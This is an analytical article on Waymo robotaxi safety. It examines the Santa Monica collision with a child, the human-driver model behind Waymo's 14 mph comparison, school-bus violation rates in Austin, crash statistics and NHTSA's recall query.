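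Waymo's response after the impact matters because a car that moves after hitting somebody can worsen the injuries if the person is under it or beside a wheel. Here the car stopped, the girl walked away, and the agent later directed the car to the curb, so the published sequence looks sound. The NTSB doesn't say how many minutes passed between these steps or how the agent checked that the girl was clear.

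### The investigation's status

PE26001 still appeared to be open in early December 2026. Claims Journal's 9 November report on the school bus recall query mentioned the Santa Monica investigation as a separate matter and gave no outcome. NHTSA's eight-month target for a preliminary evaluation had passed in late September.

The delay is little indication of which way the agency is leaning. An earlier NHTSA investigation of Waymo took 14 months, according to *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), an article by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The investigation covered 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions, and the agency closed it in July 2025 without finding systemic safety violations. If PE26001 takes as long, it will end in about March 2027.

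NHTSA could then close the case or move to an engineering analysis, and Waymo could file a recall at any point. A recall would be more contentious than the one over school buses, because Waymo might have to accept that a car driving below the speed limit had a safety defect.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol also met Waymo and reviewed the collision, KQED reported in January. The DMV said it was working with the NTSB and NHTSA. Unlike them, it can suspend a company's permit to run driverless cars in the state.

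## Would a human driver have hit the child harder?

Waymo's main defence of the Santa Monica collision is that a human driver would have hit the child harder. In its post of 28 January, Waymo says a "peer-reviewed model" shows that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, compared with under 6 mph for its own car. The company says the difference demonstrates its system's "material safety benefit".

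The comparison starts when the girl came into view, with the human driver already going 17 mph. It measures how quickly each driver reacts but doesn't test whether a careful person would have been driving that fast beside a line of cars at a school.

Waymo doesn't name the model in the post. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, links the claim to NIEON, Waymo's benchmark for a non-impaired driver with "eyes on the conflict". He is probably right, because NIEON represents a fully attentive driver.

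### How the model times a reaction

The timing part of NIEON comes from *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022), by Engström, Liu and colleagues at Waymo. The paper starts from the idea that drivers respond to surprises. A driver following another car on an open road expects it to keep going. If the car ahead brakes for no visible reason, evidence builds up that the expectation was wrong, and the driver behind acts once there is enough evidence.

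To apply this to a recording, an analyst marks two moments. The first is when the driver could have seen something that contradicted the expectation, such as brake lights coming on. The second is when the evidence has become clear, which for a braking car means that its image is growing in the driver's view faster than a set rate. The time between the two moments is the ramp-up time, and the model predicts the driver's response from it:

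response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

Response time runs from the moment the danger first appears and includes moving a foot to the brake. The driver starts braking after 0.63 seconds if the danger is obvious at once, or after 1.10 seconds if it takes a second to become clear.

Engström and colleagues don't give rules for pedestrians, though they say such rules are possible in principle. A pedestrian rule might work like their rules for a car crossing the driver's path. Response time would be measured from when the girl emerged from behind the Suburban, and the ramp-up would last from then until she entered the Waymo car's lane. She was moving fast and had little distance to cover, so the ramp-up time was probably under half a second. The published formula would then give a response time of 0.63 to 0.87 seconds.

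*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) adds the driver's actions to this timing. The modelled human driver's braking increases for a little over a quarter of a second to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², or about 0.85 g, which is an emergency stop on a dry road. The modelled driver can also swerve, but Waymo hasn't said whether it swerved in the Santa Monica simulation.

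### How well tested is it?

Engström and colleagues fitted their formula to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 Americans. They left out drivers who had looked away from the road or seemed drowsy or intoxicated. Longer ramp-up times went with longer response times, but the correlation was 0.55, which leaves about 70% of the variation in response times unexplained.

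They then compared the formula with average response times from four driving simulator studies. In the study with the quickest drivers, the formula predicted 0.94 seconds and the real average was 1.04. In the study with the slowest drivers, it predicted 2.36 seconds and the real average was 3.16. That is reasonable for such a simple formula, but none of these drivers was reacting to a pedestrian.

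Scanlon and colleagues say Waymo has since used other recordings to model response times in many more kinds of conflict. They don't publish the numbers, so outsiders can't check the response time behind the 14 mph figure.

They did test the whole model, by simulating both NIEON and Waymo's system in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In the 16 cases that required emergency action, Waymo's system avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. Both avoided every collision with a pedestrian, and the crashes that either failed to avoid all involved a vehicle turning left at an intersection. The test supports Waymo's claim that its system reacts faster than an attentive person, but it includes no case in which the faster reaction kept a pedestrian from being hit.

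Waymo's description of the model as peer-reviewed is at least partly fair. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of this type of model, cites a 2024 publication by Engström and colleagues, so the timing part of the model had probably passed peer review by January. The test of the full model had been available from Waymo since 2022, but SAE International didn't publish it until April 2026, more than two months after the company made its claim. Reviewers of these papers assessed a general method and could not check how Waymo applied it to the Santa Monica collision.

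### A quarter of a second

The distance a car needs to slow down depends on its starting speed, its final speed and how hard it brakes:

d = (v₀² − v₁²) / 2a

Here v₀ and v₁ are the two speeds in metres per second and a is the deceleration. If the car brakes steadily at 0.8 g, or 7.85 m/s², on a level, dry road, it travels about 3.2 metres (10.6 feet) while slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph, and about 1.2 metres while slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph.

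On these assumptions, the Waymo car started braking 2 metres earlier than the modelled human would have. A car covers 2 metres in 0.27 seconds at 17 mph, so the whole difference between the two impact speeds comes from braking about a quarter of a second earlier.

The result changes with the strength of the braking, as long as both drivers brake equally hard:

| Braking | 17 to 6 mph | 17 to 14 mph | Waymo's head start | 10 mph to a stop |
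|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 4.3 m | 1.6 m | 0.36 s | 1.7 m |
| 0.8 g | 3.2 m | 1.2 m | 0.27 s | 1.3 m |
| 1.0 g | 2.6 m | 0.9 m | 0.21 s | 1.0 m |

NIEON's more gradual braking adds about a metre to each of the first two distances, but the head start is still about 0.25 seconds.

A head start of that size is believable because a computer doesn't have to move a foot between pedals. If the modelled human took 0.63 seconds to respond, the Waymo car began braking quickly, roughly 0.4 seconds after the girl appeared.

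The figure of 14 mph looks more precise than it is, though, and Waymo would have done better to give a range. With NIEON's braking, a person who reacted a tenth of a second sooner would have hit the girl at about 11.5 mph, and one who reacted a tenth of a second later at about 16 mph. The formula missed the simulator averages by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

A person driving at 17 mph would very likely still have hit the child. They would have braked later and reached her path about a fifth of a second earlier than the Waymo car. A child running at 3 metres per second covers about 60 centimetres in that time, so the car would have hit her nearer the middle of its front instead of at the right headlight.

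Waymo also chose a demanding standard for human reflexes. Scanlon and colleagues say that no human driver is always this attentive. An older rule of thumb, which Engström and colleagues criticise, gives drivers a fixed 1.5 seconds to respond to a surprise intrusion. At 17 mph, a car travels 11.4 metres in that time. If the modelled human responded in 0.63 to 0.87 seconds and hit the girl at 14 mph, she must have appeared when the car was only about 7 to 9 metres away. A driver who needed 1.5 seconds would have hit her at the full 17 mph.

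*Knowing When to Move* reports that, in near misses, a model with a fixed reaction time started braking later than real drivers. Waymo dropped the fixed reaction time, which made its comparison fairer to human drivers, at least on reaction speed.

### What 6 mph and 14 mph mean for a child

Waymo published two impact speeds but no estimate of the injuries they would cause. A car at 14 mph carries about 5.4 times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 6 mph. An object lands at 6 mph after falling 37 centimetres, less than the height of a chair seat, and at 14 mph after falling 2 metres, about the height of a doorway.

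The comparison with a fall is only a rough guide. The front of a car gives way more than pavement does, but a child may also hit her head on the road afterwards. Her height matters too, because it determines which part of her body an SUV strikes first.

Researchers usually estimate injury risk with curves fitted to records of real crashes. For pedestrians and cyclists, Scanlon and colleagues use curves that Nie and others published in 2013, based on accidents in the Chinese city of Changsha. These curves give the average risk of serious injury for the people and vehicles in the data, and the risk for a 9-year-old hit by an electric SUV could be quite different. Crash records also tend to miss unreported minor collisions, which can make low speeds look more dangerous than they are.

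Some people have claimed much more than the two speeds support. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) describes defenders of Waymo who argued on X that a human driver would have left the child gravely injured or probably dead. A 14 mph impact can seriously injure a child and occasionally kill one, but "probably dead" is an exaggeration, because 14 mph is about the landing speed of a 2-metre fall, which most children survive. Koopman exaggerates in the other direction when he says Waymo came very close to a fatal crash, which is hard to reconcile with an impact below 6 mph, if Waymo's figure is right.

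The girl was still much better off being hit at 6 mph than at 14 mph. If a human driver would really have approached at 17 mph, Waymo's system probably prevented a worse injury.

### The human who starts at 17 mph

Koopman mainly objects that the model leaves out everything a driver should do before the child appears. His standard, as with the school buses, is a careful and competent driver. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. He thinks a careful driver would have slowed down for the drop-off traffic or taken another route.

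Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that NIEON, the human driver model, "inherits" the automated car's driving, including its speed, up to the moment of conflict. It doesn't cover how drivers handle places where something may be hidden from view. This is a sensible way to isolate reaction and braking, but if Waymo's car approaches too fast, the modeled human does too.

In one of the Chandler reconstructions, the modelled human, NIEON, did worse than the real driver because the model used the Waymo system's speed. The real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned across their path. NIEON was travelling at the limit, and its risk of serious injury was slightly higher than in the original fatal crash.

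The approach speed mattered much more in Santa Monica. At 0.8 g, a car stops from 10 mph in about 1.3 metres, well within the 3.2 metres the Waymo car had for braking. If the girl had appeared with the car in the same place, even the slower-reacting human, who took 0.63 seconds to respond, would have stopped from 10 mph almost 2 metres before reaching her. The car would have covered 2 metres less during that response than it would have at 17 mph.

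A driver with ordinary reflexes travelling at 10 mph would have done better than Waymo's computer did at 17 mph. On the same assumptions, the modelled driver would have stopped in time from any speed up to about 13 mph.

Besides speed, the model leaves out a driver's early preparation to brake. According to Engström and colleagues, how quickly people respond depends on what they already expect, and their formula can't account for a driver who moves a foot to the brake because of an earlier warning sign. A driver who saw a school, a crossing guard and a line of parents' cars might have done that, and so could have responded faster than the model predicts, even at 17 mph.

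Waymo's research also suggests that anticipation deserves more attention than reflexes. In the Chandler simulations, its system faced 36 avoidable crashes in which somebody else made the first mistake. It avoided 20 through ordinary precautions such as slowing early, and another 12 by emergency braking or steering.

### Is it fair to expect more caution?

Changing Lanes is somewhat sympathetic to Koopman's standard but raises several problems with it. Two good drivers may pass the same school at different speeds, and nobody thinks either is wrong until there is a crash. Software, however, needs its instructions in advance. If every collision counts as proof that the car should have been going slower, no automated car can ever be cleared of blame for one.

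The newsletter itself finds this a weak defence in Santa Monica, because the signs of danger were obvious beforehand. That seems right, since NHTSA had already asked whether the car was cautious enough given facts available to it before the girl appeared, such as the school and the time of day.

Another worry is that regulators will turn each company's explanation of a crash into an unwritten rule. Companies might then keep their cars away from busy streets, leaving those trips to human drivers who may be drunk or distracted. But a robotaxi that slows beside a school queue still replaces a drunk driver on the rest of its route. The newsletter suggests setting requirements in advance for a few obvious places, including school zones during operating hours, and stating that a crash elsewhere doesn't automatically mean the car was at fault. This would answer most of the complaint about hindsight,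 though on 24th Street the rule would also have had to cover the stretch just after the 15 mph zone.

Waymo's defenders could also reply that real drivers don't slow down much, even if they should. If attentive parents usually pass the queue at 17 mph or more, then Waymo's modelled human fairly represents an ordinary driver.

The evidence on this is thin. *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* (College Towns, 2026) describes a Saturday visit to the school, where stop signs are about 50 yards apart. It estimates that a reasonable driver could go no faster than about 20 mph there, and says cars should creep through at drop-off time. If 20 mph is the practical maximum on a quiet Saturday, the Waymo car's 17 mph seems brisk for a school morning. But the article includes no speed measurements and mostly describes the streets right beside the school. It also says the Waymo car was speeding, because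 it places the collision inside the 15 mph zone. The NTSB does not place it there.

Koopman is asking about careful drivers, so even good measurements of typical drivers wouldn't fully answer his question. An attentive driver can still drive too fast for the conditions.

### Waymo's newer model

In June 2026 Waymo introduced another benchmark, Reference Driver (ReD). Waymo (2026) says it represents a "careful, competent human driver" and can show how such a person anticipates risks and avoids conflicts. That is close to what Koopman had asked for.

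Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the research behind ReD. Their simulated driver repeatedly predicts what other vehicles might do and makes a new plan when the current one looks bad enough. They tested it with a car braking ahead, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane and a car turning into the driver's path, but not with a pedestrian. They adjusted the settings by hand to match human behaviour in the first two situations, then kept them for the third.

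They also don't show how fast a careful driver would pass a school. The simulated driver weighs the risk of a collision against other goals, including keeping to a desired speed. In the test with a braking car, the desired speed was the speed at which the driver started. To use the model for 24th Street, researchers would have to set the desired speed and how much risk the driver will accept to keep it. Unless they took those settings from real drivers near schools, their choices would largely determine the result. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics could at least test how much the result depends on the settings.

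### What would settle the matter

Investigators could use the car's logs to confirm Waymo's figure for the car's impact speed. To check the figure for the human driver, they would also need to know the response time Waymo used in its model of that driver and the moment from which it measured that time.

Missy Cummings told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including what the child was doing before she emerged. If an attentive person could have seen her getting out of the car or moving towards the gap, the model should have the human driver start reacting earlier, which would lower the predicted impact speed.

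The approach speed is a separate question that requires data on human drivers. The school surveillance camera that recorded the collision may also have recorded people driving past the same queue that morning. Waymo's cars track the vehicles around them, so the company may have measurements from many other school mornings. Investigators could rerun Waymo's model starting from the speeds of drivers who slow down for the queue. If those drivers still pass it at around 17 mph, Waymo's comparison is fair. If they pass it below about 13 mph, the same model would predict that a careful human wouldn't have hit the girl at all.

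## Do Waymo's cars pass school buses more often than people do?

In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that the company's "safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers", Blad reported. Koopman, a prominent critic of Waymo, wrote that month that, by a back-of-the-envelope analysis, Waymo's record was "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers.

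Peña gave no violation rate to support his claim. Koopman points out that in Waymo's other statement that month, to an Austin television station, the company said only that it was "invested in demonstrating" better performance than human drivers. A company can be invested in demonstrating this without achieving it. The one figure in the statement, 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians, doesn't measure how often the cars stop for buses.

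### Koopman's arithmetic

Koopman compares the share of Waymo's cars caught passing a bus with the share of everyone else's:

1. Austin ISD had recorded 24 violations by Waymo cars, and Waymo had about 200 cars in the city. 24 / 200 = 12%.
2. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds.
3. The relevant part of Austin has roughly 700,000 residents and about two cars per household. Koopman doesn't give a household size, but 2.4 people per household would mean about 580,000 cars.
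4. 7,000 / 580,000 = 1.2%, which he rounds to 1%.
5. 12% is about ten times 1.2%.

The violation counts are the strongest part of this comparison. The same bus cameras recorded both groups and the same people reviewed the footage, so Waymo's cars did not face closer scrutiny. The count of 7,000 violations by human drivers also seems to cover the same months as Waymo's 24, since Travis Pickford of the school district's police mentioned the two figures together. If it covers a longer period, people passed buses less often than Koopman assumed.

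The vehicle counts are less certain. Harris (2026), in an April post, used just over 100 Waymo cars and 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin. With Waymo's 25 violations by then, that gives one violation for every four Waymo cars and one for every 263 other vehicles, so Waymo's rate is about 65 times as high. But greater Austin includes suburbs with their own school districts, and the cameras on Austin ISD's buses can't record drivers who never leave those suburbs. Koopman's smaller area more closely matches where the cameras operate.

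The most serious flaw in both calculations is that they assume a robotaxi and a private car are equally likely to encounter a school bus, even though the private car is parked for most of the day.

### The same violations, counted per mile

Waymo reported 10.7 million driverless miles in Austin through December 2025 and 15.8 million through March 2026. With 200 cars, that increase works out to about 280 miles per car per day, several times what a private car usually covers.

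Waymo hasn't published its Austin mileage for 19 August to 12 January, the period of the 24 violations. It drove about 10 million miles there during 2025 and was expanding, so 6 million for those five months is a reasonable guess. That would make the rate about 4 violations per million miles.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that people drove 9,440 million miles in the whole Austin urban area in 2024, excluding interstates and freeways. Five months of that is about 3,800 million miles, so 7,000 violations come to 1.8 per million miles. But only about two-fifths of the urban area's people live in the part Koopman counts. If two-fifths of the miles are driven there too, the human rate is 4.6 per million miles.

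| Method | Waymo | People | Waymo's rate relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per car, Koopman's figures | 24 per 200 cars | 7,000 per 580,000 cars | 10 times |
| Per car, Harris's figures | 1 per 4 cars | 1 per 263 cars | 65 times |
| Per mile, whole urban area | 4.0 per million | 1.8 per million | 2 times |
| Per mile, Koopman's area only | 4.0 per million | 4.6 per million | 0.9 times |

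The bottom row seems the fairest of the four, but it is still a rough estimate. Robotaxis do a lot of their driving in the evenings and on weekends, when no school buses are out. If the share of Waymo's miles driven during school bus hours were half the share for people, its relative rate would double to about 1.7. A fleet with a true average of 24 violations could also easily have had 15 or 35 by chance, and that alone widens the 0.9 to a range of about 0.5 to 1.3.

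The tenfold figure doesn't hold when passes are counted per mile instead of per car. The public numbers don't support the claim "superior to human drivers" either. They are consistent with Waymo's cars passing school buses about as often as people do, within a factor of two.

Koopman's standard is a careful and competent driver, who almost never passes a school bus with its lights flashing. Four violations per million miles fails that standard even if the average Austin driver is no better.

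### The missing denominator

The comparison should be based on how often cars meet a stopped school bus with its signals on, and miles driven are a proxy for that. Passing 24 of 10,000 such buses is a much better record than passing 24 of 500.

In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo for the number of school bus encounters. It also asked how Waymo monitors whether its cars obey the signs and lights on buses, which would help show whether the company was detecting its own violations. The public has only Peña's statement that the cars safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country.

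If Waymo's cars met 5,000 school buses a week in total, its Austin cars, with roughly a tenth of the mileage, might have met 500 a week, or 9,000 over about 18 school weeks. The 24 violations would then be one in 375 encounters. If the total were 2,000 a week, they would be one in 150. Peña didn't define an encounter. If he counted parked or moving buses, the violation rate for buses loading children would be higher.

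The fairest comparison would count only encounters in which nothing ahead blocks the driver's way, because a car waiting behind two stopped cars can't easily break the law. Waymo could identify those encounters from its logs.

Nobody has the comparable figure for human drivers, because stop-arm camera systems are designed to identify drivers who pass illegally, not those who stop. Austin ISD might be able to produce one by counting every car that stopped on a sample of complete bus routes, if the video still exists.

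The NTSB counted five violations by human drivers and one by a Waymo car in the 12 January incident, but these counts don't show how many human drivers or Waymo cars could have passed the bus and didn't.

Outside Austin, even the number of violations is uncertain. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents around its buses, although Waymo drives far more there than in Austin. California's more lenient rule for oncoming traffic on wide roads may explain some of the difference. Violations may also have gone unrecorded. Koopman says the Atlanta reports depended on somebody happening to see the car.

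### How often people do it, and how often a child dies

U.S. drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services. The association asks school bus drivers to count the illegal passes they see on a single day, then scales the count up to all buses and a whole school year. The estimate depends on how typical that day was and how accurately bus drivers can count passes while driving.

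Austin's camera data provide a rough check on the survey's estimate. The country has around half a million school buses, so 42 million passes over 180 school days is about one per bus every two days. Austin's 519 buses recorded 7,000 violations in about 85 school days, or one per bus every six days. Austin's rate may be lower because its drivers are more law-abiding than most. The district also counts only violations confirmed by two reviews, while the survey counts any pass a bus driver notices.

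Federal crash records link only a few deaths a year to drivers illegally passing school buses, or roughly one death per 10 million illegal passes.

Peña is right that none of Waymo's Austin violations involved a collision, but 24 passes are far too few to be reassuring. By the rule of thumb for trials without a failure, 24 harmless passes are compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per pass. Nobody thinks the risk is anywhere near that high, but human drivers could also have passed 24 buses, or even 24,000, and very probably not killed anyone.

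The violation count can't show whether Waymo's cars are more or less dangerous than people when they pass a bus. They may be less dangerous, since they don't text and they brake quickly for a child they can see. But they could be more dangerous if they fail to allow for a child who is still hidden behind the bus.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's evidence on crashes is much better than its evidence on school buses. Waymo's figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, including 21 million in Austin. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance, it reports:

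- 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death
- 82% fewer crashes causing any injury
- 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed
- 93% fewer crashes injuring a pedestrian, with 7 against an expected 93

The January claim of 12 times fewer pedestrian injury crashes is the same result in another form, because a 92% reduction leaves about one-twelfth.

Waymo calculates these figures by dividing the number of crashes it must report to NHTSA by its mileage. The human rate comes from police crash records and state mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since a mile downtown is riskier than a mile in the suburbs. It counts every crash, regardless of fault.

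People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. This adjustment favours Waymo, and the true share of unreported crashes may vary from city to city. But without the adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Chance doesn't explain the pedestrian result either. The 95% confidence interval for seven crashes is about 3 to 14. That is 84% to 97% fewer than the 93 expected, ignoring any error in the 93.

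Waymo goes a little further in its publicity, saying that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, based on an estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes. It presumably says "at least" because each injury crash hurts at least one person, but 841 is an estimate and the true number could be lower.

Waymo also pools data from every software version it has used. Koopman complained in January that most of its miles predated the software that was passing school buses. This is less of a problem now because Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. Over those six months, its total pedestrian injury crashes rose from 5 to 7, while the expected number rose from 66 to 93. The later total adds Atlanta, so the totals aren't exactly comparable, but the newer software seems to be about as good at not hitting pedestrians as the old. One of the two extra crashes is presumably the Santa Monica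 collision.

### What outside researchers found

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each reported crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This avoids comparing minor robotaxi crashes, such as a scraped bumper, with only those human crashes that were reported to police.

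Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

The pedestrian result is far less certain because Waymo had only one such crash. Its rate could have been anywhere from 97% lower than people's to 69% higher. In Austin, Waymo had two crashes of any kind in about half a million miles, a rate slightly above the human one. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) rightly warns that the Austin sample was small.

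The study isn't completely independent of Waymo. It relies on Waymo's mileage figures, and two of its three authors had helped write a research checklist with Waymo staff. But the team judged the crashes itself, used a different method, and still found a large reduction.

They also say that a driverless car isn't necessarily safe just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

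We can't conclude much about deaths from these data. People in the IIHS data were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so Waymo's record of none in 50 million could easily have been luck. Waymo says that even its much larger total mileage is too small to compare fatal crashes separately. Deaths of children at school bus stops account for only a tiny fraction of fatal crashes.

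### Why both claims can be true

A car can have very few crashes and still break the school bus law often, because most illegal passes don't end in a crash. If Waymo's cars had illegally passed ten times as many buses in Austin, the injury statistics would probably look the same.

Nearly half of Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes comes from collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 crashes compared with an expected 404. To avoid these collisions, a car has to detect other vehicles quickly and predict accurately where they will go. Stopping for a school bus is a different task because the car has to stay stopped even when the road ahead looks clear.

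Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in response to the IIHS study that data from millions of miles should count for more than "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. That's good advice about crashes, but the equivalent data for school buses would be counts of encounters and violations, and only Waymo can publish both for its cars.

### Who repeats the mistake?

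Pickford said about 98% of people who got a stop-arm violation in the first semester didn't get a second. Koopman concludes that human drivers are "more trainable" than a Waymo robotaxi, whose software had been caught 24 times.

The tickets may well change drivers' behaviour, but the 98% is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because most people would have avoided a second ticket anyway. If the cameras had caught 7,000 passes at random among 580,000 cars, and no ticket had changed anybody's behaviour, only about 0.6% of the cited cars would have been caught twice. The actual repeat rate was higher, at 2%, probably because some drivers are habitual offenders.

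Koopman also counts Waymo's 200 cars as 200 drivers when he calculates its violation rate, but as one driver when he discusses repeat offenses. Treating the software as one driver makes sense because every car runs the same program, but that driver then covered about 6 million miles in five months. An average American would need more than 400 years to drive that far and might get several tickets in that time.

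The rest of the argument is still serious. A person who gets a ticket already knows how to stop for a bus and can do it the next morning, but Waymo had to find out why its cars weren't stopping. The cars kept passing buses after the company was told about the problem and finished its update.

Software partly makes up for this, because Waymo can correct every car within days once it has a fix that works, whereas Austin would have to persuade thousands of drivers one at a time, then start again with the next year's new drivers. In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls that each seem to have covered its whole fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, which Waymo had fixed with software before it filed. The other was for cars entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo had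 no full remedy for this, so it stopped its cars from using freeways at all.

Because the cars share the same software, a bad update can spread as fast as a good one. A whole robotaxi fleet can get worse on the same day, as Waymo's did after the August 2025 release, while seven thousand careless drivers would not. The fleet has also grown by nearly half since the December 2025 recall, so a fault that occurred just as often in each car would now cause nearly 50% more violations.

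## March to December 2026: new violations and a federal check on the recall

On 25 March 2026 a Waymo car illegally passed an Austin ISD bus that had stopped for students. The district reported it, and the NTSB added the case to its Austin investigation, according to News Radio KLBJ's *NTSB Looking Into Another Report of Waymo Taxi Illegally Passing AISD Bus*. The violation came 22 days after the NTSB published its preliminary findings on the 12 January incident.

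The NTSB hasn't given a cause. Local radio reports don't include the street name or whether the car stopped first. News Radio KLBJ brings up the remote helper's wrong answer in January, which could suggest that a helper was involved again, but the station has no information on whether one was. If a helper did give another wrong answer, Waymo had already had ten weeks to change the question or how the car responds to the answer. If the car drove on without a helper's input, the software remedy is in more doubt.

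Before the violation on 25 March, the last known incident was on 14 January. Austin's schools were probably open for about nine of the ten weeks in between, so at the earlier pace of roughly one violation per school week, the district's cameras should have caught about nine. A batch of violations doesn't seem to have gone unreported, because Harris still gave the total as 25 in April, and the incidents of 14 January and 25 March would bring the known total to only 26.

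So Waymo's cars probably got better at this during the winter. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, told the Senate in February that Waymo had already added further fixes, but he didn't describe them.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* adds that the NTSB is reviewing other Waymo incidents in the city, including cars that drove past lowered railway crossing arms and one that went the wrong way on the University of Texas campus. The article may be wrong about this, because it also dates the start of the NTSB's investigation to 2025, when only NHTSA was investigating, and News Radio KLBJ mentions similar incidents without connecting them to the NTSB.

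### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to check whether the December 2025 recall had worked. It also closed PE25013, the preliminary evaluation that had begun with the Atlanta incident, after almost 13 months, against a target of eight. Closing the evaluation didn't clear Waymo, because NHTSA was still investigating the same concern through the recall query.

*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), from the news blog Bot Mutiny, quotes NHTSA's filing. NHTSA wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses that had their signals on. "A majority" of them happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo says it finished installing the fix.

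NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Whether the remedy was adequate depends partly on how NHTSA defines the defect. Claims Journal describes a defect that could make a car pass a school bus "after initially slowing or stopping". The car on East Oltorf Street did that on 12 January, so the remedy failed under this definition. But in its recall report, Waymo blames a specific software fault that prioritized getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped. If NHTSA defines the defect by that fault, it would not cover a violation caused by a remote helper's wrong answer, and Waymo could say that its remedy worked.

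Waymo shouldn't get much credit for that. A recall is supposed to remove a safety risk, and a child in front of the bus faces the same risk whichever part of the system failed. NHTSA's second question matters because if the later incidents had another cause, the agency could seek a new or expanded recall.

The query covers 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that this is nearly three quarters of the company's vehicles. The share is smaller if the fleet has 4,488 cars, the number in each of Waymo's late November recalls. About 1,600 cars would then be outside the query. Some use the sixth-generation system, and others are probably fifth-generation cars that joined the fleet after the school bus recall. If the remedy is inadequate, NHTSA will need to find out whether these cars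 have the same problem.

### Where does the "majority" come from?

News reports on the query mostly repeated the 2025 counts of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. That is confusing, because the Austin violations can't be part of a majority that came after Waymo finished the fix. FOX 7 Austin reported that all 19 happened by 14 November, which was before then.

Adding every incident made public since then doesn't produce a majority either:

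| Incidents | Up to 17 November 2025 | After 17 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 19 | 7 |
| Atlanta's first six | 1 to 6 | 0 to 5 |
| Atlanta's later three | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 20 to 25 | 10 to 15 |

Austin's seven later incidents are the five from 1 December to 12 January, one on 14 January and one on 25 March. Spotlight South Cobb News counts the September incident among Atlanta's first six, so at least one happened before the cutoff, but the dates of the other five aren't public. The last row counts the three violations that raised Atlanta's total to nine as new, though they could be older violations found in a later review of footage.

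Even with every doubtful Atlanta case counted as late, that makes 15 incidents after the fix and 20 before it.

NHTSA must therefore have unpublished cases, unless it left out many of the early ones. If it counted every incident in the table, it would need at least six more from after the fix for post-fix incidents to be a majority, or 16 if all the doubtful Atlanta cases happened before the fix. Unpublished incidents from before the fix would raise those numbers.

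It could have left some out. Bot Mutiny found that NHTSA's summary lists only eight citations from Austin ISD, far fewer than the district's own count of violations. But the summary also has a separate count of incidents reported by the manufacturer, and NHTSA marks both that number and the total as confidential. Waymo's reports are the most likely source of the missing cases. NHTSA's information request of 3 December 2025 covered the whole country and included cases in which the stop arm was only starting to extend, which a school district might not count.

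### A majority could still mean an improvement

Public descriptions of NHTSA's filing don't give an end date for its data. Without knowing how long a period NHTSA counted, its "majority" isn't enough to conclude that the fix did nothing or made things worse.

If NHTSA knew of 30 incidents between the start of the 2025 school year and 17 November, and 31 afterwards, the first period averaged 2.3 incidents a week over about 13 school weeks. Whether the rate then rose or fell depends on when NHTSA's data end. If they end around 20 January 2026, when Waymo's answers were due, the second period had only about six school weeks, and the rate would have more than doubled to about five a week. If they run to the opening of the query in November 2026, the second period had about 35 school weeks, and the rate would have fallen by more than 60%. The drop per car would be larger, because Waymo's fleet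 grew during that year.

Both versions fit the word "majority". Both also reflect badly on the recall, since Waymo was supposed to have removed the defect by 17 November, but only one suggests that the cars were getting worse. NHTSA could clear up much of this by publishing the incidents by month, which wouldn't reveal anything about how Waymo's software works.

### "No citations since March"

In response to the query, Waymo said it had "made significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre and Bot Mutiny report the claim about citations, which is consistent with the last known violation having occurred on 25 March.

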